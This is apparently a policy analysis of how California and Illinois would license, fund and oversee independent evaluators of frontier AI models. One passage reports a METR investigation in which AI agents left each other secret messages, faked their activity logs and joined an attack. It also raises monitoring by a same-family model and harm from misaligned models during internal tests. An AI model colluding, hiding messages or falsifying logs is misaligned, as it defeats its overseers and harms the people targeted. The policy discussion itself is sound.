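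The recommendations Newsom released on November 18 go well beyond the laws he had signed ten weeks earlier. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

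Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a story from the news site CalMatters, reports that California would license IVOs and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or expertise. The state would consider having officials assign evaluators to developers. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

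These proposals would need new legislation, and legislators can start introducing bills on December 7. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His statement, as quoted in the story, doesn't mention independent evaluation, so that part may be harder to pass.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois has already made outside audits mandatory. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write and follow a safety framework much like California's, and hire a third party every year to audit whether they complied.

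The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the Illinois bill after it passed. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. In a report signed by the lead auditor, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest. The developer publishes a summary.

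The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but there is no agreed equivalent for frontier AI. The developer picks the auditor, and the committee's summary mentions no state license or list of approved firms. A developer could presumably choose an ordinary accounting firm, a specialist in testing models, or a new company with little experience in either field.

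Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model's hacking ability before release. The auditor can ask for the raw results and check the date, the model version and the number of attempts. These checks would catch a developer that tested an older version or left out a bad result. But the auditor doesn't have to repeat the test or say whether it was hard enough.

The attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security may read the full reports. The emergency agency's budget for this work and the number of technical staff assigned to it are hard to find. The agency doesn't need many staff, because with five large developers, one reviewer could spend a month on each report and have seven months left for questions and incidents. That reviewer would have to be good enough to notice when an auditor had asked the wrong questions, because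 probably nobody else in the state government would.

| | California, as signed | California's recommendations | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use an outside evaluator? | No | Yes, at every stage | Yes, once a year |
| Who decides which evaluators are qualified? | Government Operations Agency | The state, through licenses | Apparently the developer |
| Who picks the evaluator for each job? | Developer | Possibly the state | Developer |
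| Who in government sees the findings? | Nobody automatically | Unclear | Attorney general and emergency agency |

### How many evaluators there are

There seems to be no reliable count of the organizations that can evaluate frontier models. METR, a nonprofit, is among the most prominent. Others include Apollo Research, EquiStamp and Transluce. Many more firms could audit a hiring tool, which requires different skills.

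The business groups that opposed AB 1405 called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They had a reason to exaggerate, but Singer and colleagues also think California needs a stronger evaluation industry.

The evaluators' staff numbers and salaries are hard to find too. Evaluators recruit from the same pool as AI companies, so they probably have to pay at least as much as Britain's AI Security Institute. Placing four evaluators at each of five developers would take 20 people, a fifth of the British institute's technical staff. At the salary of $196,000 assumed earlier, they would cost $3.9 million a year, which the developers could easily pay. Finding 20 qualified people who don't already work for a developer, a government institute or an existing evaluator would be much harder.

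Mandatory audits would probably attract more people to the work by giving evaluators steadier demand. Evaluators can't be sure now that developers will want their services next year, so hiring staff is risky. A mandate would also attract firms that are mainly good at producing reports, and a state would have to be able to distinguish them from competent evaluators.

### Who controls the access and the money

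Evaluators depend on developers for almost everything they need. Some now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it.

If a developer allows 1,000 test runs a day, shared equally among five groups, each group gets 1,000 runs in five days, enough to try 50 different tasks 20 times each. If the model fails a task all 20 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Three weeks of access would allow 84 attempts per task, and if all of them failed, the group could rule out a success rate above 3.5%. A state could improve evaluations a great deal by setting a minimum period of access.

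Better tests are also expensive. A client asked EquiStamp to build a harder hacking test using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with ten flaws would cost up to $1 million before anyone ran it, and it would lose much of its value once the vendors fixed the flaws or a model learned the answers. A state agency would struggle to defend such purchases to its legislature, especially if it kept the flaws secret from the people whose software was vulnerable.

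METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is some evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company and still report embarrassing findings about it. According to Mission Local, METR found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

But OpenAI also gave METR about $400,000 in free model use for the inquiry, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, so the model might have had trouble recognizing the behavior it was looking for. Investigators could reduce this risk by having people, or another company's model, recheck a random sample of the logs. Such investigations would also strain public budgets, since twenty a year would cost $8 million in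 model use alone, most of what Congress allocated to the national testing center.

The attack was also already public, and a company whose model has misbehaved in private has less reason to invite outside evaluators in. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, described the same "soft pressure" to California senators in October.

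SB 813's ban on payment that depends on the result won't remove the pressure on evaluators to please their clients. An evaluator with three equally large clients loses a third of its income if one leaves over a harsh report, even if no contract ties payment to the result. It would help much more if the state assigned evaluators and developers paid into a common fund, because an evaluator could then write a harsh report without losing its next job. California's air regulator already gets this kind of independence from its certification fees.

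Anthropic has suggested pooled or government funding too, along with giving evaluators access to unredacted risk reports and the freedom to publish their criticisms. Anthropic would be one of the companies evaluated, but these suggestions would make its evaluators more independent.

California's recommendations would instead add a surcharge to what developers pay evaluators, to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud for AI. If five developers each paid $4 million a year for evaluations, a 10% surcharge would raise $2 million. That could be useful if evaluators could use CalCompute. Under the current voluntary system, though, a surcharge would make developers less likely to hire an evaluator.

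### The arguments over private evaluation

Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, argues that private evaluators can adapt to new technology faster than a regulator can. Its examples include the board that sets American accounting standards and LEED, which certifies environmentally friendly buildings. The Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, argues that technical requirements written into law may be out of date before they take effect.

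This is probably the best argument for the model. A private evaluator can rewrite its hacking tests every three months, which a state that needs eight months to hire an engineer can't do. But the Alliance was praising a bill in which a commission would set and update the standards. Since August, SB 813 has had no commission and no standards, so the evaluators will choose their own. Fathom's comparisons are also a little generous. The accounting board writes rules for others to apply, and a mistake in certifying an office building is unlikely to do as much harm as failing to notice that an AI system can help someone make a biological weapon.

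BSA thinks California is moving too early. SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, outside accreditation or independently validated methods. A state designation could therefore make a weak evaluator look credible to customers and courts. BSA would prefer international standards, and one committee has already published more than 20 on AI. It also wants companies to assess their own high-risk systems.

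BSA is right about the missing qualifications, and the Government Operations Agency could fix much of this in its criteria. BSA is less convincing when it says it is premature to designate evaluators while California doesn't generally require audits. The business groups fighting AB 1405 said it was premature to require audits while there were so few qualified auditors. If the legislature accepted both arguments, it would never designate evaluators or require audits. OpenAI, a BSA member, also supported the Illinois act, which is much stricter than SB 813.

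TechNet, another trade group, worries about conflicting state rules because Ohio and Connecticut have been considering their own versions. States could avoid most of these conflicts by accepting one another's designated evaluators. SB 813 already directs the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable.

Some safety advocates object for the opposite reason. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that companies shouldn't pursue research that might kill everyone unless they can prove it is safe. An evaluator who looks for danger and finds none has proved much less, particularly after 20 attempts in five days. A state that publishes a list of approved evaluators might encourage people to treat a clean report as proof of safety.

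The disagreement is about what should happen when nobody knows whether a model is safe. If a company has to prove its model safe and no accepted method of proof exists, the rule amounts to a ban on new frontier models. People who think extinction is a serious possibility may consider such a ban justified, but no state has come close to accepting one. Evaluators can still find dangers that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the objection is a better argument against overconfidence than against having evaluators.

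Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a capable model that doesn't share its developer's goals could do harm during training or internal tests, before a pre-release evaluation begins. The Hugging Face attack, which came out of an internal test, supports his argument. An annual audit like Illinois's could find such an incident months later, while the on-site evaluators that Newsom's order proposed might see it happening.

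### How much skill a state needs

Judging an evaluator is partly ordinary administrative work. An experienced licensing official can check who owns a company, who pays it and whether it has a conflict-of-interest policy. Existing accreditation bodies could check its cybersecurity. The official would have more trouble judging whether a team has the "sufficient technical expertise" that SB 813 mentions.

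The state could use the test suggested earlier for New York's proposed licensed examiners, in which applicants look for weaknesses planted in a model. The test needs to be fairly long. Suppose a good evaluator has an 80% chance of finding each weakness, a poor one has a 50% chance, and the chances are independent.

| Planted weaknesses | Pass mark | Good evaluators who pass | Poor evaluators who pass |
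|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% |
| 30 | 20 | 97% | 5% |

If the state tested applicants on ten weaknesses, it would approve about one poor evaluator in six. Using thirty would be much more reliable, but someone has to invent them, keep them secret and replace them when applicants start telling each other about them. That takes people who have tested models themselves. California and New York could share the cost, since an evaluator's skill doesn't vary by state.

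The state should also recheck some finished evaluations, because a firm may use its best people to pass the licensing test and then assign its newest people to evaluate developers' systems. If 15 organizations apply in a year and each takes three weeks to assess, that is 45 weeks of work. Rechecking five evaluations, at a month each, would add five months. Two experienced people could do all of this, and a third would allow for vacations and resignations.

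Three staff would cost about $840,000 a year, based on the air regulator's operating cost per post. That is about a sixth of the lower estimate for AB 1405's registry, and much less than a state would need to test frontier models itself. The final version of SB 813 doesn't let the agency charge evaluators who apply, so California would have to find the money elsewhere. The state would also have to give these staff the right to read the evaluations.
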